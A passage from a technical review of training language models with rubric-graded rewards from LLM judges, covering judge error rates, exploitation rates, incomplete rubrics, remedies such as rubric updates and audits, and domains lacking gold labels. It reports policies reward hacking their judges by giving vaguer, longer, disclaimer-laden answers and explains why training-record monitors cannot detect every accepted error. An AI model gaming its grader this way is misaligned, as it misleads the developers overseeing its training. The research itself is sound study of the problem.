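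Exploitation also made the answers worse. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Because the weaknesses were artificial and the bonus was large, the experiment shows how exploitation develops, but not how often it happens with real judges.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the errors that judges make without any help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on about 12,500 medical prompts and twice on about 19,800 science prompts, each prompt with its own rubric. In each field, the two runs differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and GPT-OSS-120B in the other.

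A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers. The panel gave credit only when all three agreed that a criterion was met, and its verdicts did not count toward the training reward. If the training reward rises and the panel's score does not, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training judge's mistakes.

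To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy on 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. They listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of those new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

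If the judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the panel rejects the one worth 3, the rate is 30%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel considered most of what the policy had "just learned" to be wrong. A more capable policy did not help. For versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the same judge, the share the panel considered wrong also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

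The rate has to be read together with the rewards, because it also rises when real progress slows. If the judge gives 10 wrong new credits and 16 right ones, the rate is 38%. If it later gives 10 wrong and 5 right, the rate is 67%, although the number of wrong credits hasn't changed.

The rewards show that something did go wrong. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, stayed near there for a while, and fell to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel graded, gave a similar picture:

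| Step | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

So the weak judge was useful for the first 200 steps, and the policy then lost about a fifth of what it had gained.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits in training as the strong one, a difference that would not have been predictable from an ordinary test of the two. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The strong judge reached a macro-F1 of about 80 in both fields, only four to six points above the weak one, which reached 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

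The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on the same test, so they agree with experts no better than the strong judge does. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a lower bound because the panel must reject a criterion unanimously. That is true if the panel's judgments define what is wrong, but three models can make the same mistake. The answers in the expert test also came from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained to satisfy a judge.

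### Three kinds of wrong credit

GPT-5.4 read the explanations for 53,447 cases where credit was wrongly given and described each failure in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error account for nearly all the cases. The paper's examples are abstract, so the table uses invented answers, graded against a real criterion from the data. The criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

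| What the judge does | Share of wrong credits | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy." |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "A slightly low haemoglobin is normal in pregnancy." |
| Accepts a related but different claim | 29.4% | "Blood volume increases during pregnancy." |

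The first answer omits the dilution. The second is consistent with the required explanation but doesn't fully state it, so a judge with that explanation available may fill in what is missing. The third is on the right topic but doesn't compare plasma with red cells.

All three answers are true. The exploitation rate counts unmet criteria, so it doesn't measure how many false statements the policy makes. A policy can raise its reward by becoming vaguer, as long as it stays close to the topic.

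The mix of errors was almost the same for both judges, in both fields and at every stage of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect basic limits of judging with a rubric, not the weaknesses of one model. Some of the similarity may arise because the same two models described and sorted every case. But the judges' prompt already instructed them to give credit only when every part of a criterion is met, so stating the rule is not enough. Splitting the pregnancy criterion into two would at least stop the first answer from getting full credit.

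### How a modest error rate becomes a large one

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on 1,000 prompts in each field. In medicine, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. A false positive rate would instead divide the false positives by the number of unmet criteria.

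The share of the judge's credits that are wrong matters more for training. Suppose the answers truly meet 30 of every 100 criteria, close to the 29.2% of rubric weight that the panel found in the untrained policy's medical answers. The weak judge credits 23.2 of those 30 and misses 6.8. It also credits 10.3 unmet criteria, so 10.3 of its 33.5 credits are wrong.

| Judge and field | Right credits | Wrong credits | Share of credits that are wrong |
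|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 23.2 | 10.3 | 31% |
| Strong, medicine | 26.8 | 4.8 | 15% |
| Weak, science | 25.6 | 19.8 | 44% |
| Strong, science | 27.6 | 5.5 | 17% |

About one in seven of the credits the strong judge gives is wrong at the start of training, before the policy can adapt, despite the judge's 92% agreement.

Whether training can tolerate such errors depends on whether they are random. Under the same assumption, the weak judge credits 77.3% of the medical criteria that are met and 14.7% of those that are not. If its errors fell at random and *m* is the share of criteria truly met, the average reward would be

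$$0.147 + 0.626\,m$$

As with the claims about Marie Curie, random errors would shrink the differences between answers, here by more than a third. That would slow the learning but not change its direction, and the reward could rise only if *m* rose. In the actual run, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward levelled off, so the errors must depend on something the policy can change, such as the wording or length of its answers.

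A consistent grading error can be harmless if it affects all answers equally. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 synthetic chatbot conversations 0.17 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but still ranked them well (a correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores). An error that raises the scores of only some answers is dangerous, because the policy learns to write more answers like those.

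### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when consistent errors turn into reward hacking. Their judge either accepts or rejects an answer and never rejects a correct one. Let *p* be the probability that the judge accepts an answer and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward is *p*, and the probability of a correct answer is *p*(1 − *q*).

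If *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while *q* rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the reward improves by ten points, but the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.45 to 0.42. In general, correctness falls at any moment when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost because wrong answers make up more of what the judge accepts. The right side is the correctness gained because the judge accepts more answers overall.

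Two effects drive *q*. The first is that accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so, other things being equal, training reinforces them more as they spread. The second depends on what correct answers have in common with accepted errors. If correct answers are more detailed than rejected ones, and accepted errors are more detailed still, a policy that learns to add detail moves past the correct answers towards the errors. If accepted errors are instead less detailed than correct answers, learning to add detail makes them less likely, which can outweigh the first effect.

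This also fits Wang and colleagues' observation that the policy found a weakness sooner when the exploitable feature accompanied good answers. No single error rate separates a safe judge from an unsafe one, because the outcome depends on which answers the judge gets wrong, and those can change as the policy changes.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate which grading errors do the most damage. They assume that before training, the quality of the policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.50. Training then multiplies the probability of an answer with reward *r* by a factor proportional to *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, so a smaller β favours high-reward answers more strongly. The table applies their formula to a judge that ranks every answer correctly, one that reverses the order of the worse half, and one that reverses the order of the better half.

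| Judge | Light training (β = 1) | Harder (β = 0.1) | Very hard (β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the worse half | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the better half | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The two faulty judges misrank the same number of answers, one among bad answers and the other among good ones, and they look almost equally good after light training. With harder training, the first judge's errors stop mattering because the policy no longer writes bad answers. The second judge's errors become decisive, and quality rises and then falls, as the HealthBench scores did with the weak judge. A test set made up mostly of obviously good and bad answers would not reveal this difference between the judges.

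### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those of the original model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

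The panel members also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

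The likely explanation is that the rubrics put most of their weight on what an answer contains and little on its errors. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second.

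The 90.2% includes criteria like the one about plasma volume, which give the judge the correct fact to look for. These account for 49.4% of the weight and are correctness criteria in the sense used for the heating problem. The remaining 40.9% rewards mentioning a topic, listing items, adding a safety disclaimer or writing in a certain style. The policy's score on the criteria that state a fact rose from 21.1% to 33.7%, so it probably did learn to include more of the required facts. Its largest gain was on disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

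These rubrics hardly check anything else in the answer, such as the false claims in the Marie Curie example. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In a sample of 200 prompts, answers that satisfied more of the content criteria also tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20 across answers to the same prompt at different stages of training). But the proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with how many of those criteria an answer satisfied (−0.01).

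The policy may therefore have added claims that were about as reliable as its earlier ones, so that each answer contained more mistakes. That would lower the panel's score for factual correctness, which is based on the number of errors. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and an answer with five or more gets a 1. Under the panel's prompt, a long list with several errors should also score below a shorter, accurate answer. The drop of 0.85 is bad for a patient who reads the whole answer, but it doesn't show that the model's individual claims became less reliable.

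Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the cause is also correlational. They didn't test it directly by training a policy on the same prompts with the weights changed. They also trained each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary across random seeds.

### Remedies

**A stronger judge** is the best-supported fix. It cut wrong credits to about a seventh of their previous number and kept the exploitation rate from climbing. It also reduced the harm from incomplete rubrics: in a comparison of all four runs, the loss in overall quality shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the science run, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judges had no rubric. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also costs far more to run than GPT-4o-mini.

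The rubric analysis suggests adding criteria that penalise errors, but there is little evidence that this helps. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to such criteria, and on its prompts the trained model's factual correctness fell by only 0.42. But the model had trained on the other rubrics rather than HealthBench's, so this comparison reflects the prompts more than the effect of penalties.

A penalty also works only if the judge detects the fault. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of chatbot replies, it identified 70% of the replies that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long. With that judge, a criterion against padding would rarely reduce the policy's reward.

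#### Updating the rubric during training

DR Tulu added criteria while its research agent trained. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing pairs of answers. For each prompt, the method samples eight answers from the current policy and eight from an earlier one. o3-mini finds differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones and uses the combined list to set the reward.

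One of their examples asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. Two answers do, but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid, and the other usefully claims that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The original rubric gives both full marks. A comparison can produce a criterion that separates them, although the model writing it has to know whether the extra claim is true. (This one is doubtful, since sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.)

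Rezaei and colleagues prove that when a rubric is missing criteria, the resulting error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of those criteria. The proof assumes that the judge applies the listed criteria correctly, so it does not cover judge error.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on expert-written science and mathematics rubrics and tested it on questions with known answers:

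| Rubric used in training | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.7% | 79.2% |
| Written by a model beforehand | 36.6% | 79.2% |
| Written by people beforehand | 36.2% | 79.9% |
| Written by people, with criteria added from single answers | 33.6% | 78.3% |
| Written by people, with criteria added from pairs | 38.1% | 80.5% |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers helped, but the gain over fixed human rubrics on GPQA-Diamond was 1.9 points, or about four questions. Adding criteria drawn from single answers made the policy worse than it had been before training, so adding criteria does not necessarily help. In a separate run on general prompts, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. After correcting for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the improvement may come from longer answers.

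Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure exploitation, which the updates are supposed to prevent. Shan and Shao also warn that changing the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift and come to depend on the model that evaluates them.

#### Rubrics that separate the best answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues use their theory to decide which answers to compare. They collect answers from strong models, score them with the current rubric, and give the top two to GPT-4.1, which finds what distinguishes them and refines the rubric. They then repeat the cycle. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

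Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with rubrics made in different ways. The last column shows how often the rubric picked the same answer as GPT-4.1 when both answers came from a stronger model, with ties counted as wrong.

| Rubric | HealthBench | PRBench finance | Agreement on good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 30.0% | 26.9% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair of fair answers | 29.1% | 26.9% | 42.2% |
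| Refined with one pair of very good answers | 31.6% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of very good answers | 35.1% | 30.2% | 47.9% |

The quality of the compared answers mattered, as the theory predicts. In longer runs, policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics did not decline until late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and supplied the preferences in the last column, so the two external benchmarks are better evidence than that column.

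The refinements may do little for factual precision, because a rubric can get better at telling good answers apart and still reward a policy for saying more. Of the changes made to the medical rubrics, the largest group (16.7%) required explicit statements or justifications, and only 6.6% added penalties.

#### Knowing when to stop

If the policy improves first and declines later, a developer can keep the version from before the decline. The training reward doesn't show when that is, because it goes on rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and then calculate how likely the same policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric in view:

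$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\bigl[\log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - \log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt and rubric})\bigr]$$

The average is per token (a word or part of a word). If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, Δ rises to about −0.11. A value near zero means the policy already writes as it would if it could see the rubric.

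In all four runs, Δ followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Δ works because the policy is far better at following a rubric it is given than at guessing one. Even before training, the policy scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts when given the rubric, against 0.25 without it. Using Δ to decide when to stop training had a modest benefit. Across three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the panel's reward, while stopping at the highest Δ lost at most 0.13%.

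The gap, Δ, compares the policy with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't be used to detect problems the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge in medicine, Δ kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one.

Moya and colleagues prove more generally that a monitor that uses only the training records can't detect whether every answer the judge accepts is correct, even if the records include all the policy's probabilities. The judge would give the same rewards if some of those answers were wrong, so training would produce the same records. A signal like Δ may still work well in practice, because real judges tend to fail in familiar ways, but it can't be guaranteed to. Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point also can't guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

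The paper's proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers by obtaining a true verdict on whether each is correct. These verdicts are used to correct the training updates, pushing the policy away from wrong answers that the judge accepted and towards correct ones. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the judge's reward. In experiments with simple decision problems and with a language model, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

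## Which domains still lack gold labels?

The audits that Moya and colleagues propose require a way to check whether an answer the judge accepted is correct. A program can check the numerical answer to a competition problem. Lawyers and physicians can check answers to many questions in their own fields, but their time is expensive and they may disagree with one another. Nobody may be able to check a new research result quickly.

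### Outcomes, rubrics and verdicts

Researchers use "label" to mean an outcome, a rubric or a verdict. An outcome is a correct final result, such as 335 s in the heating problem. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supplies outcomes for 100 public questions in the style of the science Olympiads, each a number, an expression or a short phrase. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,316 criteria for reproducing the results of 20 machine-learning papers, written with help from an original author of each paper. A verdict is an expert's judgement of whether a particular answer meets a particular criterion. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,347 verdicts on reports about physics, chemistry, finance and consulting.

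Developers can test a judge directly only with verdicts on individual answers. If a judge gives an answer 2 points for its formula, knowing that the correct time is 335 s doesn't help a developer decide whether the judge was right. The rubric doesn't settle this either, because it lists the formula but not which answers contain it.

Experts can also state a preference, which is less specific than a verdict. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts ranked two or more versions of the same piece of office work. A ranking shows which version an expert prefers, but not which requirements that version meets.

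Verdicts are harder to collect than rubrics because an expert writes a rubric once for each question, but every new answer needs its own verdict on each criterion. *PRBench* has 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions about law and finance, and tested 20 models. Grading one answer per question from each model by hand would have taken 387,120 verdicts. Instead, experts graded two models' answers to 101 questions, or about 3,550 verdicts per expert if those questions have the average number of criteria. Training adds to the work because the policy keeps changing and old verdicts go out of date.

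The table shows which labels exist for each domain. A dash means that none of the datasets discussed here supplies that label.

| Domain | Correct outcomes | Rubrics | Expert verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Short answers, formal proofs | Official marking schemes; model-written ones for the 145 problems in ProofBench | Scores for 435 proofs in ProofBench and 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench |
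| Research mathematics | Only for results with a formal proof | – | – |
| Software | Unit tests, such as those for the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified | Model-written only | – |
| Reproducing AI research (PaperBench) | Published results of 20 papers | 8,316 criteria | Partial reproductions of 5 papers |
| Expert science (FrontierScience) | 100 short answers | 60 ten-point rubrics | – |
| Reports on science and business (ProfBench) | – | 80 tasks | 7,347 |
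| Medicine (HealthBench) | – | 48,562 criteria | 60,896, all on 34 shared criteria |
| Law and finance (*PRBench*) | – | 19,356 criteria | Two models' answers to 101 questions |
| Office work (GDPval) | – | – | Preferences only, for 220 tasks |
| Research plans (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*) | – | Model-written, for thousands of papers | Comparisons of 100 pairs of plans |
| Forecasts | After the event | – | – |
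| Open-ended AI research | – | – | Reviews of two projects |

Competition mathematics has the best supply of gold labels, with outcomes, marking schemes and graded proofs for the same kind of problem. The reasons labels are missing differ across the other domains, so more money would help some much more than others.

### When checking takes too long

ProfBench's 80 tasks took experts between 800 and 1,600 hours to create, or 10 to 20 hours per task, not counting the reviewers' work. Wang and colleagues recruited 38 professionals to write requests they might give a junior colleague. For each request, the same person wrote about 15 to 60 criteria and graded reports by three models against them. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria.

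The graders had written the criteria and knew exactly what they meant by them, so others might have found their verdicts hard to reproduce. To test this, the team had two more experts regrade 1,127 of the verdicts. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for any number of graders) of 0.912.

With these verdicts, the team could measure how well each judge did in each field. The table gives macro-F1 for three of the judges.

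| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.9 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 76.3 |

GPT-5 scored 22 points higher in physics than in chemistry, so a developer who had gold labels only for physics and assumed that the score carried over would badly overestimate how well it grades chemistry. No judge in the test scored above 70.2 in chemistry, including Gemini, which had the highest overall score.

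The verdicts can also show whether a judge favours one model's answers. GPT-4.1-nano scored o3's reports 14.5 percentage points lower than the experts did, but scored Grok 4's only 0.7 points lower. The full-sized GPT-4.1 scored both about 5 points too high, so it favoured neither.

Attempts to reproduce a research paper take even longer to grade. Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on the rubric for each paper, dividing the requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. At an average of 416 criteria per paper, grading one attempt could take up to 104 hours, and the team found that it took tens of hours.

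They therefore collected verdicts only for partial reproductions of five papers, with some reproductions adapted from the original authors' code. Against these verdicts, a judge using o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 and cost about $66 per attempt. A judge using o1 reached 0.84 and cost $830 per attempt.

Auditing a judge takes far fewer expert verdicts than building a benchmark. Suppose about 15% of the judge's credits are wrong, as with the stronger judge that Mahmoud and colleagues used in medicine. Estimating that share to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 540 verdicts on randomly chosen credits. That is roughly as many as ProfBench has for six tasks, at about 92 per task. The developer would need more in practice, because verdicts on the same answer tend to be correlated, and would have to repeat the audit as the policy changed. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle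 to using experts for the reward itself, but a smaller one to auditing a judge occasionally.

### When experts disagree

In law and finance, collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the uncertainty. Independent experts who reviewed the finished criteria in *PRBench* agreed with 93.9% of them, which leaves about one disputed criterion per question. When two experts judged whether the same answers met the criteria, their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.589).

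The two figures use different measures and answer different questions. Two lawyers may agree that an answer should warn the buyer of a company about inherited liabilities, but disagree about whether an answer that only recommends checking for hidden debts has given that warning. Experts who approve a rubric may therefore still apply it differently.

There may also be few people qualified to settle a dispute. The questions in *PRBench* cover 114 countries and dependencies and 47 parts of the United States. A lawyer trained in one of these places may not know the law in another.

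Another problem in office work is that experts care about more than correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as 1 minus the distance between two graders' scores. Agreement between two experts was 70.8%. Random choices would give 50% with no ties, or 56% if a third of the choices were ties, so the experts often preferred different versions.

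An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, but it was less reliable on work by capable OpenAI models. The team excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't handle them. Some required software it couldn't run, for example.

These preferences would be a poor reward for correctness even if everyone agreed on them. Claude Opus 4.1 got the best results overall and was especially strong on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy. A policy trained on such preferences could raise its reward by producing better-looking slides. The preferences are also slow to collect. Each model's results come from 1,980 comparisons that took over an hour each on average, which adds up to about a year's work for one person.

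Wang and colleagues discarded any FrontierScience question on which the writer and reviewer couldn't reach a consensus. This makes the labels more reliable, but a judge may do better on the remaining questions than on ordinary scientific work, where experts do disagree. The short-answer set has less biology than physics or chemistry because the team found it harder to write biology questions with verifiable answers.

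The same team wrote research questions that should take a scientist at least three to five hours, and used GPT-5 to grade the answers with ten-point rubrics. They say that model and human judgments did not differ meaningfully. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and tied for first place with 25%. Expert grades for several models' answers, like those in ProfBench, would show whether GPT-5 graded its own answers more generously.

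### When the outcome comes late or never

The best test of a research plan is to carry it out. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* gives several reasons why this is rarely practical. Most research questions have no digital simulator. Even in machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer, AI agents struggle to carry them out. In medicine, testing the flawed plans of a policy still in training would waste resources and could be unethical.

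The researchers therefore trained the policy on rubric scores. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals, partly because they thought those plans were more likely to lead to good results. Their opinion is useful, but it is still a prediction about how experiments would turn out.

Professional advice has a related problem, because the outcome often shows what happened after one choice but not what the other would have led to. Some questions in *PRBench* ask whether to go to court or to arbitration. If the client chooses arbitration and loses, the advice may still have been right. A patient can also recover after receiving the wrong dose. An outcome that depends so much on chance is a weak label for a single answer, though it can be useful across many similar cases.

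Forecasts do get a clear outcome, but the developer has to wait for it and then needs a lot of them. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score,

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a certain kind of event has a 70% chance of happening, and that one model always forecasts 70% and another always forecasts 60%. When the event happens, the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.16. When it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.36, so the worse forecaster comes out ahead.

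The better model's score is lower by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question typically varies by about 0.09, so it takes around 340 independent questions for the average difference to be twice its standard error. A developer who trains a model on forecasts about the next five years would have to wait five years for the outcomes, and the model would be obsolete by then.

A rubric could grade a forecast's reasoning immediately, such as by checking whether the policy started from how often similar events have happened. But until enough outcomes were known, nobody could tell whether meeting that criterion makes this policy's forecasts more accurate.

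### When few people can check the work

In research mathematics, people who understand the subject are scarce. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

If a new theorem has no Lean proof, a specialist must follow the whole argument to check it, and for some results only a handful of people may be able to. With a Lean proof, a mathematician only has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. A ProofBench-style marking scheme isn't available for a new theorem, because those schemes were written from reference solutions, which a new theorem doesn't have.

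The best-qualified reviewers of open-ended AI research may be people who have already studied the same question. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took questions from unpublished papers and had the original authors review what AI agents produced. The agents did all the engineering, but those reviewers rejected both results. Such reviewers are hard to deceive about their own subject, although they might undervalue an approach that differs from theirs. Two reviews are far too few to test a judge.

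Some claims in alignment research can't be checked yet. If a paper proposes a training method meant to keep a much more capable model honest, experts can examine the argument and the experiments on current models, but they can't test the method on a model that nobody has built. Their verdict is therefore a label for the quality of the evidence, not for whether the claim is true.

### When the label is wrong

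Gold labels can be wrong even where they exist. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, which runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

In software, the label is a set of tests, and tests can reject working code. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 problems from SWE-Bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the problems OpenAI didn't audit, but these 82 or so alone make up 16% of the benchmark. Raghavendra and colleagues used the same benchmark to test their rubrics for code, so some of the patches they counted as failures may have been correct.

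Wrong labels cause more trouble as the policy improves. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the checker marks every answer to those questions incorrect. The table shows how many of the answers marked incorrect are actually right.

| Answers that are truly correct | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 7% |
| 80% | 24% | 17% |
| 95% | 10% | 49% |

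A developer who reads through a weak policy's failures will mostly find real mistakes, whereas about half of a strong policy's failures are due to errors in the dataset. Label errors may therefore become obvious only once models can solve most of the problems.

Even the original researchers' code can be an unreliable standard. Starace and colleagues found that code published with research papers was often incomplete or contained bugs, and they didn't expect it to get a perfect score on the rubric for its own paper. Grading a policy's code by comparing it with the published code would sometimes penalise correct work.

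### What can stand in for an expert?

Developers can get gold labels without having to find errors if they plant the errors in correct work, as Ospanov and colleagues did with proofs. The method needs correct work to start from, so it suits mathematics better than legal advice or research plans. It also assumes that the planted errors resemble those the policy makes. If a policy has learned to write vague answers that satisfy the judge, a test with precise but false statements won't detect the problem.

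Published papers are another source, because their authors have already worked out what a good answer to the research question contains. ResearchQA takes its criteria from survey articles in this way. For research plans, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* describes a more elaborate procedure:

1. A language model reads a paper and extracts up to three research goals, each with 15 proposed criteria and a reference plan.
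2. A second model keeps the ten best criteria for each goal, then selects the best goal for each paper.
3. During training, a frozen copy of the original policy grades new plans. It sees the criteria, but the policy being trained doesn't.
4. The grader also checks each relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. A criterion counts as met only if that part violates none of them.

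The machine-learning set has 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper. Experts approved 84% of the extracted criteria they reviewed.

In one published example of what can go wrong, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. One rubric criterion requires the process to be fully automatic, which is part of the goal. Another requires the process to decide when to stop by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation. That requirement isn't in the goal and looks like a feature of the original paper's method. A plan with another sensible stopping rule could lose the point, just as an unexpected proof can lose points under a marking scheme.

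A plan can satisfy the automation criterion by claiming to be automatic, and the judge cannot run the plan to check. The seven guidelines may catch an empty claim, but the grader applying them is no more capable than the policy was before training.

Survey articles combine the work of many groups, so criteria taken from them should depend less on one team's choices. But the criteria still leave out anything discovered since the survey appeared, so a policy that finds a newer and better answer gets no credit for it, and may lose credit if the answer contradicts the survey.

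Some developers replace a slow outcome measure with a faster one. PaperBench has a version in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. Starace and colleagues found that scores on this version correlated only weakly with those on the full one (0.48 for o1). Code that looks right often doesn't produce the paper's results. The code-only score may still be useful for detecting large improvements, but a policy trained on it would be rewarded for code that looks right, even when it doesn't reproduce the results.

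For forecasts, a developer can use questions about past events from after the policy's training data ends, so the outcomes are available at once. This works only if the policy hasn't seen the outcomes, and a single later document in the training data or in web search results can reveal them.

Agreement among several models is the easiest substitute for gold labels to obtain, but its reliability depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 0.1% of wrong answers, but if they all accept the same ones, the rate stays at 10% and the second and third judges catch no additional errors.

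The developer can't tell these two situations apart by counting how often the judges agree, because judges also agree when they are all right. Expert verdicts can distinguish them. The ProfBench results for chemistry are a reason for caution, because Wang and colleagues tested models from many companies and the best all scored close to 70. If those models were wrong about different criteria, a vote would help, but if they shared the same gaps in their knowledge of chemistry, a panel would agree on wrong verdicts. Comparing each model's verdicts with the experts' would show whether their errors overlap.
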